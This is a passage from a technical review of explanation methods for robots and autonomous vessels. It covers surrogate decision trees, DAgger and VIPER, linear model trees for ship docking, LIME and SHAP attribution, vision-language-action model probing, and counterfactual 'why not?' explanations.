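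Adding one record to the ten-record log reproduces this mistake. In the new record, the vessel is surveying, the progress type is still "travelling" and there is no obstacle. It ends up in the transit leaf with the five real transit records, and no feature can separate it from them. The leaf keeps the majority label, so the explanation for the new record is wrong. A neural network trained on the same features would be wrong too, because it could not tell the six records apart.

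The team suspected that their features lacked a state variable from inside the autonomy software. Other errors supported this suspicion, as the surrogate also failed to recognise cases where a vessel had found an obstacle and started replanning but was still carrying on with its objective. The team also calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The values for Scenario 3 were identical to those for Scenario 1, when the vessel really was in transit, so they did not reveal the error.

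The almost equal accuracy of the tree and the neural network fits this diagnosis. When records share the same feature values but show different behaviours, every model has to get some of them wrong. The highest accuracy that any model can reach on a set of $N$ records is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_x \max_b \, n(x, b)$$

where $n(x, b)$ is the number of records with feature values $x$ and behaviour $b$. The study does not report this ceiling, but anyone with the log can calculate it in moments. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that more training data could improve accuracy. If the models are already close to the ceiling, more data with the same five features will hardly help, and the team should look for a sixth.

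The missing information may be visible from outside the software. A surveying vessel moves back and forth in parallel lines, so a feature calculated from its recent positions might show that the survey has begun. If the vessel still reports its behaviour during real missions, the explanation layer could also compare that report with the surrogate's prediction and withhold the explanation whenever the two differ. This check would have caught the error in Scenario 3, but it would not catch a correct prediction made for the wrong reason.

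### Why 99% accuracy in the field is not an improvement

The team then tested the tree on 1,331 records from a real trial with both vessels, and it predicted 99% of the behaviours correctly. This was higher than its accuracy in simulation, but the field test was easier because, for practical reasons, it left out the hold-position behaviour. In simulation, the tree had confused this behaviour with others in both groups of errors that the team describes.

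Leaving out one difficult behaviour can change the overall score a great deal. For example, if a surrogate is right for 50% of hold-position records and 99% of all others, and a fifth of the records are hold-position, its accuracy is 89%. Without those records, the same surrogate scores 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rise from 90% to 99% could happen without any improvement in the model. For a fair comparison, the team would have to remove the hold-position records from the simulation results as well, and then report the accuracy for each remaining behaviour.

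In the trial, a surrogate trained entirely in simulation still worked on real vessels, so a supplier may be able to collect most of the data without going to sea. But this was only one trial, on a river, and the few errors were again confusions between survey and transit, as in Scenario 3.

### Covering states that are missing from the log

A surrogate used as a controller makes more and more mistakes as it drifts into states missing from the log. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* quantifies this effect for a model that makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the original controller visits. If mistakes didn't affect which states the model visited next, it would make about $T\epsilon$ of them in $T$ steps. When they do, the expected number can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the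 expected number rises from one to as many as 100, or a mistake at every step.

In one of the paper's tests, models learned to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to escape when standing right next to one. Models trained only on these recordings often got stuck beside obstacles, and adding more recordings of the same planner did not help.

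DAgger, the paper's algorithm, collects the missing examples by running the tree in a simulator and recording what the robot's own policy would do in each state the tree reaches. The developer adds these examples to the data, fits a new tree and repeats the process, then keeps the tree that performs best in validation. In a racing game, a car driven by a model trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, while a model trained only on a human's driving did not improve with more laps of data.

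An explanation layer does not control the robot, so its mistakes do not push the robot off course. It must still handle unfamiliar states when the robot enters one or an operator asks a "what if?" question. DAgger only partly solves this problem, because it collects states that an imperfect copy of the robot would reach, and these may not include the emergencies that operators ask about. Staging those emergencies in a simulator is more direct. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach on a small scale, using training data from noisy runs of a learned controller with extra emphasis on the unstable first two seconds.

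DAgger also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a cart that chooses the wrong action in an empty aisle does less harm than one that does so in front of a person. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the original controller's estimates of how much reward will follow from each action. The importance of a state $s$ is

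$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected reward from following the original policy and $Q(s, a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ first and following the policy afterwards. The weight is large when the worst available action would be very costly, and zero when the choice makes no difference. VIPER draws its training records in proportion to these weights, so the tree uses more of its questions on the states that matter.

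This makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to play the video game Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that even VIPER's trees are larger than necessary for the performance they achieve.

VIPER needs more than the controller's inputs and outputs, because it estimates rewards from a learned controller's internals or from the probabilities the controller assigns to each action. A buyer of a finished robot will rarely have either, and hand-written autonomy software may not contain them. An integrator could imitate VIPER by giving extra weight to records that involve people or near collisions, but the weights would reflect the integrator's judgement.

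A surrogate can also have faults that the robot does not have. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly. They then used a formal check, which covers all possible starting positions instead of a sample, and found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original neural network did not fail in that case, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have reported a weakness it did not have.

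### Linear model trees for docking a ship

The trees described so far are best suited to choosing among a few actions. A ship's thrusters need continuous commands, such as a force of 43 kilonewtons at an angle of 12 degrees, and an ordinary tree can only approximate these with many fixed values. A linear model tree also divides the possible states into regions, but it gives each region a simple formula instead of a fixed action.

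Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, fitted such a tree to a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network receives nine values, which describe the vessel's position, heading and speed, the nearest obstacle and whether the vessel has hit anything. It then sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them. In each leaf, the tree predicts a command $y$ from the state values $x_f$ with the formula

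$$y = \sum_f a_f x_f + C$$

and the share of the command that it attributes to feature $f$ is $a_f x_f$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such terms. Suppose the formula in one leaf is thrust = 2 × distance − 10 × speed + 5. At a distance of 20 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, the distance contributes 40 and the speed −30. The explanation would be that the distance pushed the thrust up with a share of 57% and the speed pulled it down with a share of 43%.

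The first tree had 681 leaves. Its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each command's range. To find enough examples of difficult situations, the team repeatedly let the tree steer and added data from the runs that failed, much as DAgger does. When the finished tree steered by itself, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network did.

The tree and the network differed most in runs where the network crashed the vessel, so the tree is least trustworthy for the runs an investigator would want explained. Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two could alert the person supervising the vessel.

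*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, a later study by Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), improved the trees by using an engineer's knowledge of the task to fix the order of the questions. To match the logic of a ship's guidance system, the algorithm had to consider the position and heading relative to the berth first, then the nearest obstacle, then the vessel's velocity. A 312-leaf tree built this way had average errors of 1.3% to 2.2%, compared with 3.8% to 7.8% for a 467-leaf tree built without the fixed order. The team could also skip the repeated rounds of data collection.

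The explanations are incomplete because they use only the formula in the leaf and leave out the questions that led there. If the tree reaches a certain leaf because an obstacle is close, but the formula in that leaf depends mainly on the distance to the berth, the obstacle will hardly appear in the explanation. A leaf that predicts a constant command gives no explanation. Both studies also took place entirely in simulation, with no external forces on the vessel, but real wind and currents have the greatest effect at the low speeds used for docking.

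### Asking an expert to speak aloud

An expert can also supply the whole tree, without any training data, as in the speak-aloud method of Chiyah Garcia and colleagues. When an operator asks why a vehicle has surfaced, for example, their system compares the expert's tree with the mission's current status and history, then lists the reasons that fit, with a probability for each. Several reasons may fit at first, and if the operator asks again later, the system may give only one, with higher confidence. The system can also explain why something has not happened, such as why a vehicle has not taken a GPS fix for some time.

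An expert may know about rare events that no log contains, such as a failure seen once in ten years of operations. This is an advantage over a surrogate trained on ten ordinary missions. But the procedure does not check the expert's account against what the vehicle does.

A team with both an expert and a log can easily test the expert's decision tree by running it on the recorded states and counting how often it predicts the right behaviour. Gavriilidis and colleagues could have done this, but their comparison of five models does not include the expert's tree. The result would have shown how much the 5,056 records added to what the expert already knew. Examining each disagreement could also have revealed a mistake in the expert's understanding or a missing feature.

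### Images, memory and continuous commands

Surrogate trees work best when a few named values describe the robot's situation. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and a tree that asks "is pixel 4,812 brighter than 0.6?" explains little about the robot's behaviour. Researchers usually avoid this by first converting the image into a list of objects. The network that Bastani and colleagues copied for Pong used images, but their tree used seven numbers, including the position and speed of the ball. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that other recent work on readable policies relies on a separate neural network to extract the objects.

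On a robot, this conversion leaves part of the decision unexplained. If the robot mistakes a reflection on the water for a boat and the surrogate receives the robot's own list of objects, the explanation will be "obstacle found". This correctly explains why the vessel turned but does not reveal the mistake. An integrator without access to the robot's list would have to install a separate detector, which may not make the same mistakes as the robot. If that detector reported an empty river, the surrogate could not explain the turn.

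A different problem arises when a robot's actions depend on its past. Suppose a robot goes to its charger when the battery falls to 20% and leaves when it reaches 80%. At 50% it may be working or charging, so the current battery level is not enough to predict what it will do. The surrogate needs an extra feature, such as whether the robot has charged since the battery was last low. Finding such features takes knowledge of the task, and adding all of the recent past makes the input very large. The Mario models in the DAgger paper used 27,152 features, including information from the last four images and the last six actions.

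Decision trees tend to grow too large to read when the commands are continuous. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to come close to the original network's performance. Linear model trees need fewer leaves, but their predictions and explanations can jump when a vessel's state moves from one leaf's region to another. Fuzzy rules can apply partially, so theirs change more gradually. Explaining each command separately can be misleading because the commands depend on each other. For instance, a thruster's angle makes no difference when its force is zero.

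Trees can also grow large when the commands are not continuous. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 questions for each agent at a depth of 15. People can still trace a single decision through a tree of this size, or have a language model summarise the path, so it can support local explanations. It is of little use as a global explanation because nobody can keep the whole policy in mind. A supplier can often avoid this problem by explaining only the choice of behaviour, as Gavriilidis and colleagues did with no more than 15 leaves, and leaving the individual thruster commands to the engineers.

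## Measuring which inputs drove a decision

Feature attribution explains a single decision, rather than the robot's whole policy, by scoring how much each input contributed to it. For example, when the inspection vessel leaves its survey line, the scores might be 0.70 for the obstacle signal and 0.15 for task progress. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, can calculate such scores from test queries. An analyst who has only a log must apply these methods to a surrogate model instead.

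### LIME

A complicated policy may behave almost linearly close to one particular state, even if no simple formula describes it everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. To explain a robot's decision in state $x$, an analyst would take four steps:

1. Perturb the state, by making many altered copies $z$ with some of the features removed.
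2. Query the policy with each copy and record the output $f(z)$, such as the probability of "avoid obstacle".
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original state, with $w_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fitted model is the one that minimises

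$$\sum_{z} w_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features the copy kept, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit on the number of features in the explanation.

The scores can expose a policy that works for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a program that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject but appeared almost only in the atheism messages. A cart that brakes for the yellow tape around a pallet bay rather than the pallets would have the same kind of fault.

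LIME works less well when the policy is far from linear even close to the state being explained. For example, if a cart stops for anything within one metre, its behaviour changes abruptly at that distance, and a linear model fits the change badly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the policy's output on the altered copies of the state, and showing the result to the user.

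### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them as the basis for SHAP. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the policy's output for this state and its average output. Feature $i$ receives

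$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages over every possible order.

Here is an invented example for the vessel, with two features.

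| Known features | Probability of "avoid obstacle" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Obstacle signal only | 0.70 |
| Task progress only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 |

If the obstacle signal comes first, it raises the probability by 0.60, from 0.10 to 0.70. If it comes second, the increase is 0.80, from 0.15 to 0.95. Its score is the average, 0.70. Task progress adds 0.05 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.85, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.95.

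Together, the two features raise the probability by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits this extra 0.20 equally between them. Someone who sees only the resulting values, 0.70 and 0.15, therefore cannot tell that task progress hardly matters unless there is an obstacle.

LIME gives slightly different scores for the same table, and they depend on how much weight each case gets. With a weight of 1 for the real situation, 0.5 for each case with one missing feature, and 0.25 for the case with neither feature, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.73 and 0.18 and a constant of 0.01. It predicts 0.93 for the real situation, where the policy's output was 0.95.

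Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the policy changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's rule-of-thumb weights violate at least one of these properties. Kernel SHAP, their model-agnostic method, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

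The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most policies cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from background data and averages the outputs. The scores depend on how the gap is filled, and this step causes most of SHAP's difficulties on robots.

### A lever and a doorway

Roboticists have adopted these methods unevenly. Saulières found only three works that use LIME to explain an agent's actions, though Yin and colleagues have since compared LIME and SHAP with fuzzy rules on a mobile robot.

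Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained a neural network to turn a lever to a chosen angle with a small robot arm. The network receives 20 values, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the gripper's distance from the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It controls three joints and the gripper. After the network was trained in simulation, the arm ran five episodes with a real lever. The researchers took background data from four episodes and explained the network's decisions in the remaining one.

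The lever's current and target angles scored highest, followed by the gripper's distance from the lever, which makes sense because the arm could not do the task without these inputs. But the joint angles scored surprisingly low, even though three of the four outputs move those joints. The researchers struggled to say whether the scores should make anyone trust the arm more or less. They used Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that relies on the network's structure, so a buyer who can only run test queries would have to use Kernel SHAP.

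Scores are easier to understand when the features are objects. Halilović and Krivić (2024), in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, applied LIME to a TIAGo robot's local planner, the program that adjusts the next stretch of a route to avoid obstacles. Their method divides the obstacles on the robot's map into segments, replaces some with free space and has the planner calculate a new path. It repeats this for many combinations of segments, then scores each segment by how much it pushed the path away from the original route.

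In one case, a trash can suddenly blocked the doorway on the robot's route, and the robot went through an adjacent doorway instead. The trash can received the highest score because without it the robot would have kept to its route. A rectangular obstacle also scored positively because without it the robot would still have left its route, but by less. Halilović and Krivić present three such cases from their laboratory and do not measure how accurate the scores are.

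### Correlated sensors and impossible states

The joint angles probably scored low because they determine where the gripper is, and so carry much of the same information as the gripper's distance from the lever. When SHAP treats features as independent, it can combine the joint angles of one posture with the gripper distance of another. No real arm could be in that state, and the network was never trained on it, so its output there may mean very little.

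In a follow-up, *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) tried a remedy called causal SHAP. The analyst lists the features in causal order, and the method then lets a change in one feature alter those that depend on it. The team put the joint angles before the gripper distances and the lever angle last. They reduced the state to eight values, ran 15 episodes on the real arm and compared causal SHAP with Kernel SHAP at three moments, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

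Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while Kernel SHAP gave more to the gripper distances. During the pull, Kernel SHAP assigned the distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. Kernel SHAP estimates which inputs the network uses directly, and causal SHAP adds the effects that pass through other inputs. If the network read only the distances, causal SHAP could still credit the joint angles, since moving the joints changes the distances. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because they agree better with human intuition, but that agreement only shows that the scores are plausible. An engineer looking for a faulty input probably wants the direct effects.

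Oddly, Causal SHAP gave the lever's angle the lowest score overall at the moment of grasping, even though the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. The software also required the team to include some causal links that do not exist, such as one from the joint angles to the opening of the gripper.

Another remedy is to fill in missing features only with combinations that occur in the log. This avoids impossible states, but it can bring back the false rule about the low battery. Suppose the robot sits on its charger with a low battery in half of the log and drives with a well-charged battery in the other half. As before, only the charger keeps the robot in place. If SHAP fills in each feature independently, the charger scores 0.5 and the battery scores 0, which is correct. If SHAP uses only the logged combinations, both score 0.25, because a low battery never appears in the log without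 the charger.

Analysts should therefore exclude states that the robot could never be in and keep those that it hasn't been in yet, such as being unplugged with a low battery. Only someone who knows the machine can tell them apart. If that is too difficult, the analyst can combine related sensors into one feature, such as "position of the arm", but loses their separate scores. Removing whole obstacles from a map, as Halilović and Krivić did, also tends to produce scenes that could exist.

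### Unstable scores and slow calculations

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same decision can produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant copies little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook. An analyst can repeat the calculation with new random copies and different values of $\sigma$, then report how much the scores vary.

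Robots can also add noise, because some path planners sample possible paths at random and can produce different paths from the same map. Halilović and Krivić avoided such planners because they could not have told whether a missing obstacle or chance had changed the path. With such a planner, an analyst could average several runs of each query, but this would take longer.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two checks. A method should explain similar cases consistently, and different methods should agree. They warn that methods can agree and all be wrong. This is a danger on a robot because LIME and Kernel SHAP both usually treat features as independent. If both gave the joint angles a low score, their agreement would be weak evidence that the angles had little influence on the decision.

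Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features. Eight features have 256 combinations and 20 have more than a million, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of them. The time needed to explain a decision also depends on how fast the policy runs. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by a set of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain a prediction by a large image network.

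The TIAGo's local planner produces a new path every 200 milliseconds, and LIME could not keep up even when it used only a few altered maps. Halilović and Krivić therefore trained a neural network on 240 pairs of maps and LIME explanations. It generates an explanation in about 0.25 seconds. Judging by eye, the researchers found its explanations slightly blurred but similar to LIME's. Because the network never queries the planner, it needs retraining after a software update, like any surrogate.

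In many cases, it is enough for a robot to save its state at each unplanned change and calculate the scores when someone asks. A delay of a few seconds matters little unless the operator has to decide immediately whether to intervene.

### Robots that follow images and instructions

Some newer robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers hide regions of the image, rather than single pixels, and measure how the robot's action changes.

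RISE, a general method for image networks, repeatedly covers about half of the image with a random pattern. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one explanation takes about 8,000 queries. At a tenth of a second per query, that would take over 13 minutes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, adapted the idea to robots. Their program blurs random regions of the image, because a blurred region looks less unnatural than a black one. It then compares the robot's action $a_k$ under each pattern with its action $a^*$ for the clear image. The score of region $r$ is

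$$I_r = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k:\, r \text{ blurred}} \lVert a_k - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of patterns and $p$ is the chance that a region stays clear. To save time, the program analyses only some of the frames and interpolates the scores for those in between.

The researchers then calculate what share of the most influential regions lie in parts of the scene irrelevant to the task, such as a wall or a reflection. Across a range of manipulation tasks, this share predicted how well a model performed in new surroundings. In a cup-stacking task, for example, the robot's actions depended more on the background, textures and shadows when it failed, and more on the arm, gripper and cups when it succeeded. A buyer could use such a test before moving a robot to a different hall, if the supplier allows queries with edited images.

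Hiding whole objects gives results that are easier to interpret. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) covered parts of the scene with background and measured how often simulated robots still completed their tasks. Hiding the target object lowered the success rate of the model π0.5 by 76 percentage points on average. OpenVLA's success rate fell by 48 points when the target was hidden and by 69 when the robot's arm was hidden. Masking the background also lowered every model's success rate, so none relied only on the objects relevant to the task.

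Researchers can test the instruction's influence in a similar way, by changing a word. When Shi and colleagues replaced "moka pot" with "frypan", π0.5's success rate dropped from 75% to 30%, but other substitutions had little effect. The robot often leaned towards the original task even when the new wording called for something else. An explanation such as "I picked up the pot because you asked me to" would then sound plausible but be false. Anyone who can give the robot an instruction can run this test, so it is one of the cheapest checks available to a buyer.

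Methods with access to the network can locate an effect more precisely. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered signals inside π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, and found that different layers were sensitive to the instruction in each. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) uses a network's gradients to score image regions, words and the robot's own state together. Its evaluation still perturbs the input from outside, by masking the high-scoring regions and measuring how much the action changes.

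### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

All these scores can miss the cause of a failure if it occurred earlier than the moment being explained. Suppose an arm grips a cup at a poor angle because of glare on its camera and drops it three seconds later. Attribution at the moment of the drop scores the inputs at that moment, when the glare has gone. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* criticises LIME and SHAP for explaining each decision in isolation, which loses the connection between decisions that depend on one another. The objection is sound, but the paper's figures for the two methods are estimates of what they could do, not measurements.

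*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) addresses this by scoring inputs by their effect on the outcome of the whole task. It divides a successful run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change. Each phase has four inputs: a room camera, a wrist camera, the arm's own position and the instruction. The program replaces some of these inputs in some phases with an average image, an average position or an empty instruction, then reruns the whole task in simulation. The Shapley formula is unchanged, except that $v(S)$ is now the probability that the task succeeds.

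In 25 of the 30 tasks used to test a variant of OpenVLA, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, the instruction was prominent early on, while the wrist camera and the arm's position became more important later. An explanation that gave "camera" a single score for the whole task would hide these changes.

To check the scores, Kim and Park removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much the robot's success fell. On this test their ranking scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by the immediate change in action and 0.28 for a random one. The blurring method of Zhang and colleagues also measures the immediate change in action, so it may misjudge which inputs matter, because the size of that change may not match its effect on the task.

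A method that needs much less computation, removing one input from one phase at a time, scored 0.78, which was not clearly worse. But it can overlook inputs that back each other up. Among pairs of inputs that appeared to overlap, the later one added only 0.025 to the chance of success when the earlier one was intact, but 0.082 when it was missing. Removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. When Kim and Park instead kept only the top-ranked inputs and removed the rest, their method did better than the one-at-a-time method, though every method scored poorly.

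The choice of replacement also affects these scores. When Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images, the rankings stayed similar (correlations between 0.73 and 0.82), but the sizes of the scores changed. They therefore rely more on the ranking of the inputs than on the exact scores, which is a sensible approach for any method that hides part of an image.

This approach needs too many runs to be practical outside a simulator. A task with five phases has 20 combinations of phase and input, and the 128 random orders that Kim and Park sampled require 2,688 runs. At 30 seconds per run, a real arm would take more than 22 hours, plus the time to reset the scene after each run. The analysis also starts from a successful run, and Kim and Park leave failed runs and real robots to future work.

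## Answering "why not?" and "what if?"

Attribution scores show an operator which inputs mattered to a decision, but not what would have changed it. If a vessel turns for home in the middle of a survey line and its battery level scores 0.7, the operator still doesn't know whether 5% more charge would have kept it on the line.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest feasible change in the robot's state that would have led to a different action, such as "with 34% of its battery left, the vessel would have carried on". A contrastive explanation compares what the robot did with the action the operator expected, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) calls the foil. An example is "finishing the line would have left too little charge to get home", which assumes no change in the vessel's situation. The two kinds overlap when an operator asks what change would have produced the expected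 action.

People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "That's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. Similarly, "Why did you turn back?" needs a different answer depending on whether it means "rather than finish the line" or "rather than wait for the weather to improve".

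Krarup and colleagues also showed 15 people videos of three automatically generated plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive patterns. The most common pattern, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. The researchers sorted the questions themselves, and "rather than leaving it out" can be added to almost any question about an action, so the participants may not always have had an alternative in mind.

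*Contrastive Explanation* describes another kind of question, which compares two real events, such as why the vessel turned back today when it carried on yesterday. This kind is easier to start answering because the explanation layer can retrieve yesterday's record and list the differences.

### Searching for the smallest change

For a robot in state $x$ with policy $\pi$, a counterfactual search looks for the state $x'$ that solves

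$$\min_{x' \in F} \; \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{r_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(x') \neq \pi(x)$$

where $F$ is the set of states the robot could really be in, and $r_i$ is the normal range of value $i$. Dividing by the range makes a change in battery percentage comparable with a change in kilometres. If the operator expected a particular action $b$, the condition becomes $\pi(x') = b$.

Suppose the vessel turns back 8 kilometres from its dock with 30% of its battery left. Its software makes it return when the battery falls below 10% plus 3% for every kilometre to the dock, a rule that only the manufacturer can see. At 8 kilometres the threshold is 34%.

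An explanation layer can find the answer by running test queries, without seeing the rule. Raising the battery to 34% is enough, a change of 0.04 as a fraction of the 0 to 100 scale. Moving the vessel to 6.7 kilometres from the dock is also enough, but if the vessel normally works within 20 kilometres, this is a larger change of 0.07. It may also be infeasible, because the vessel cannot move 1.3 kilometres closer to the dock and stay beside the same turbine. The search therefore returns the battery change.

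### When the answer fits only the surrogate

Without test queries, the layer has to search a surrogate model fitted to a log. Suppose every mission in the log took place 7 kilometres from the dock, where the hidden rule gives a threshold of 31%. The surrogate learns to predict a return below 31% and ignores distance. It matches the whole log and correctly predicts today's return at 30%. But a search on the surrogate gives the answer "with 31%, the vessel would have carried on", which is false at 8 kilometres, where the real threshold is higher.

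Counterfactual searches are especially prone to this error because they look for the exact point where the prediction changes. A surrogate can be right about nearly every record and still misplace that point. Gavriilidis and colleagues' system for survey vessels uses a surrogate to answer questions including "What if?", so its counterfactual answers carry the same risk.

A test query would expose the false threshold, but it checks only one moment. Suppose the vessel needs another 20 minutes to finish the line, stays 8 kilometres from the dock and uses 0.25% of its battery per minute. With 34%, it would continue briefly and then turn back. Replaying the rest of the mission in a simulator shows that the vessel needed 39% to finish the line.

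| Battery when the vessel turned back | Surrogate's prediction | Result of one test query | Result of a full replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | Carries on | Turns back | Turns back |
| 34% | Carries on | Carries on | Turns back almost at once |
| 39% | Carries on | Carries on | Finishes the line |

An operator who asks why the vessel didn't finish the line needs the last figure, 39%, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. If the real vessel uses more power against the current than the simulated one, the figure is too low.

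### Counterfactuals for continuous commands

With thrusters or motors, almost any change in the state changes the command slightly, so the search also has to decide how different a command must be to count. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, balance three aims: a small change in the state, a large change in the command, and few altered values, because an explanation with fewer changes is easier to follow. In simplified form, the search minimises

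$$|x - x'| + \lambda \, n(x, x') - \mu \, |y - y'|^2$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the original and alternative commands, $n$ counts the state values that differ, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance. If the operator asks about a particular command $Y$, the last term becomes $+\mu|Y - y'|^2$, so that the search aims for that command.

The method uses a linear model tree as a surrogate for a neural controller. It starts from the leaf that contains the current state and orders the other leaves by how many branches of the tree separate them from it. It then solves the problem separately within the nearest leaves, where the surrogate is a simple formula. Finally, it runs the controller on the state it found and reports the controller's own command. This last step would have caught the false 31% threshold, and it guarantees that the robot would give the stated command in the stated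 state. The change may still not be the smallest possible, because leaves that are close in the tree may describe quite different situations.

Gjærum and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright and on the docking vessel from their earlier studies. Averaged over 250 states, an explanation took 0.21 seconds for the pendulum and 0.036 seconds for the vessel, which is fast enough to use during operation.

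Some of the states were physically impossible. The controller received the position of the pendulum's tip as coordinates $x$ and $y$, and an explanation that changed only one of them usually implied a rod of a different length. Describing the position by the pendulum's angle solved the problem. Another option is to add the constraint $x^2 + y^2 = L^2$, where $L$ is the length of the rod. The docking vessel is harder because its state values depend on each other in ways engineers may not be able to list. For example, the distance to a fixed obstacle cannot change while the vessel stays in the same place.

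The explanation for the vessel involved so many values that the researchers put it in a table instead of a sentence. They did not test whether it helped anyone. It would probably be more useful to engineers than to operators, especially as a diagnostic tool. If a tiny change in the state produces a very different command, the controller may be unstable near that state.

### Forcing the operator's alternative into a plan

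Many questions concern a whole plan, such as why one robot carries both pallets. Changing a single state value rarely answers them. A planner, the program that produces such plans, works from a planning problem: the starting situation, the available actions with their conditions and effects, the goal, and a measure of cost. Krarup and colleagues answer a "why not?" question by adding the operator's alternative to this problem:

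1. The operator selects an action that the plan leaves out.
2. The program rewrites the problem so that completing this action sets a marker, and makes the marker part of the goal.
3. The original planner solves the new problem.
4. A separate checker confirms that the new plan is also valid for the original problem.
5. The operator sees both plans side by side, with their costs and differences highlighted, and can ask another question.

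Similar changes can forbid an action, reverse the order of two actions or restrict an action to certain times. The method requires the planning problem and a way to run the planner, but no knowledge of how the planner searches.

In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the planner's solution, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry moves both pallets, which takes 20.0 minutes. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so an operator might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up. Forcing Tom to do so makes the plan take 23.5 minutes. A robot cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so Tom has to prepare the destination shelf first and come back, while Jerry waits with the other pallet for Tom to move out of the way. The display shows the extra time, but the operator has to read the steps to work out the cause, and some people who tried the system wanted it to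 give the reasoning too.

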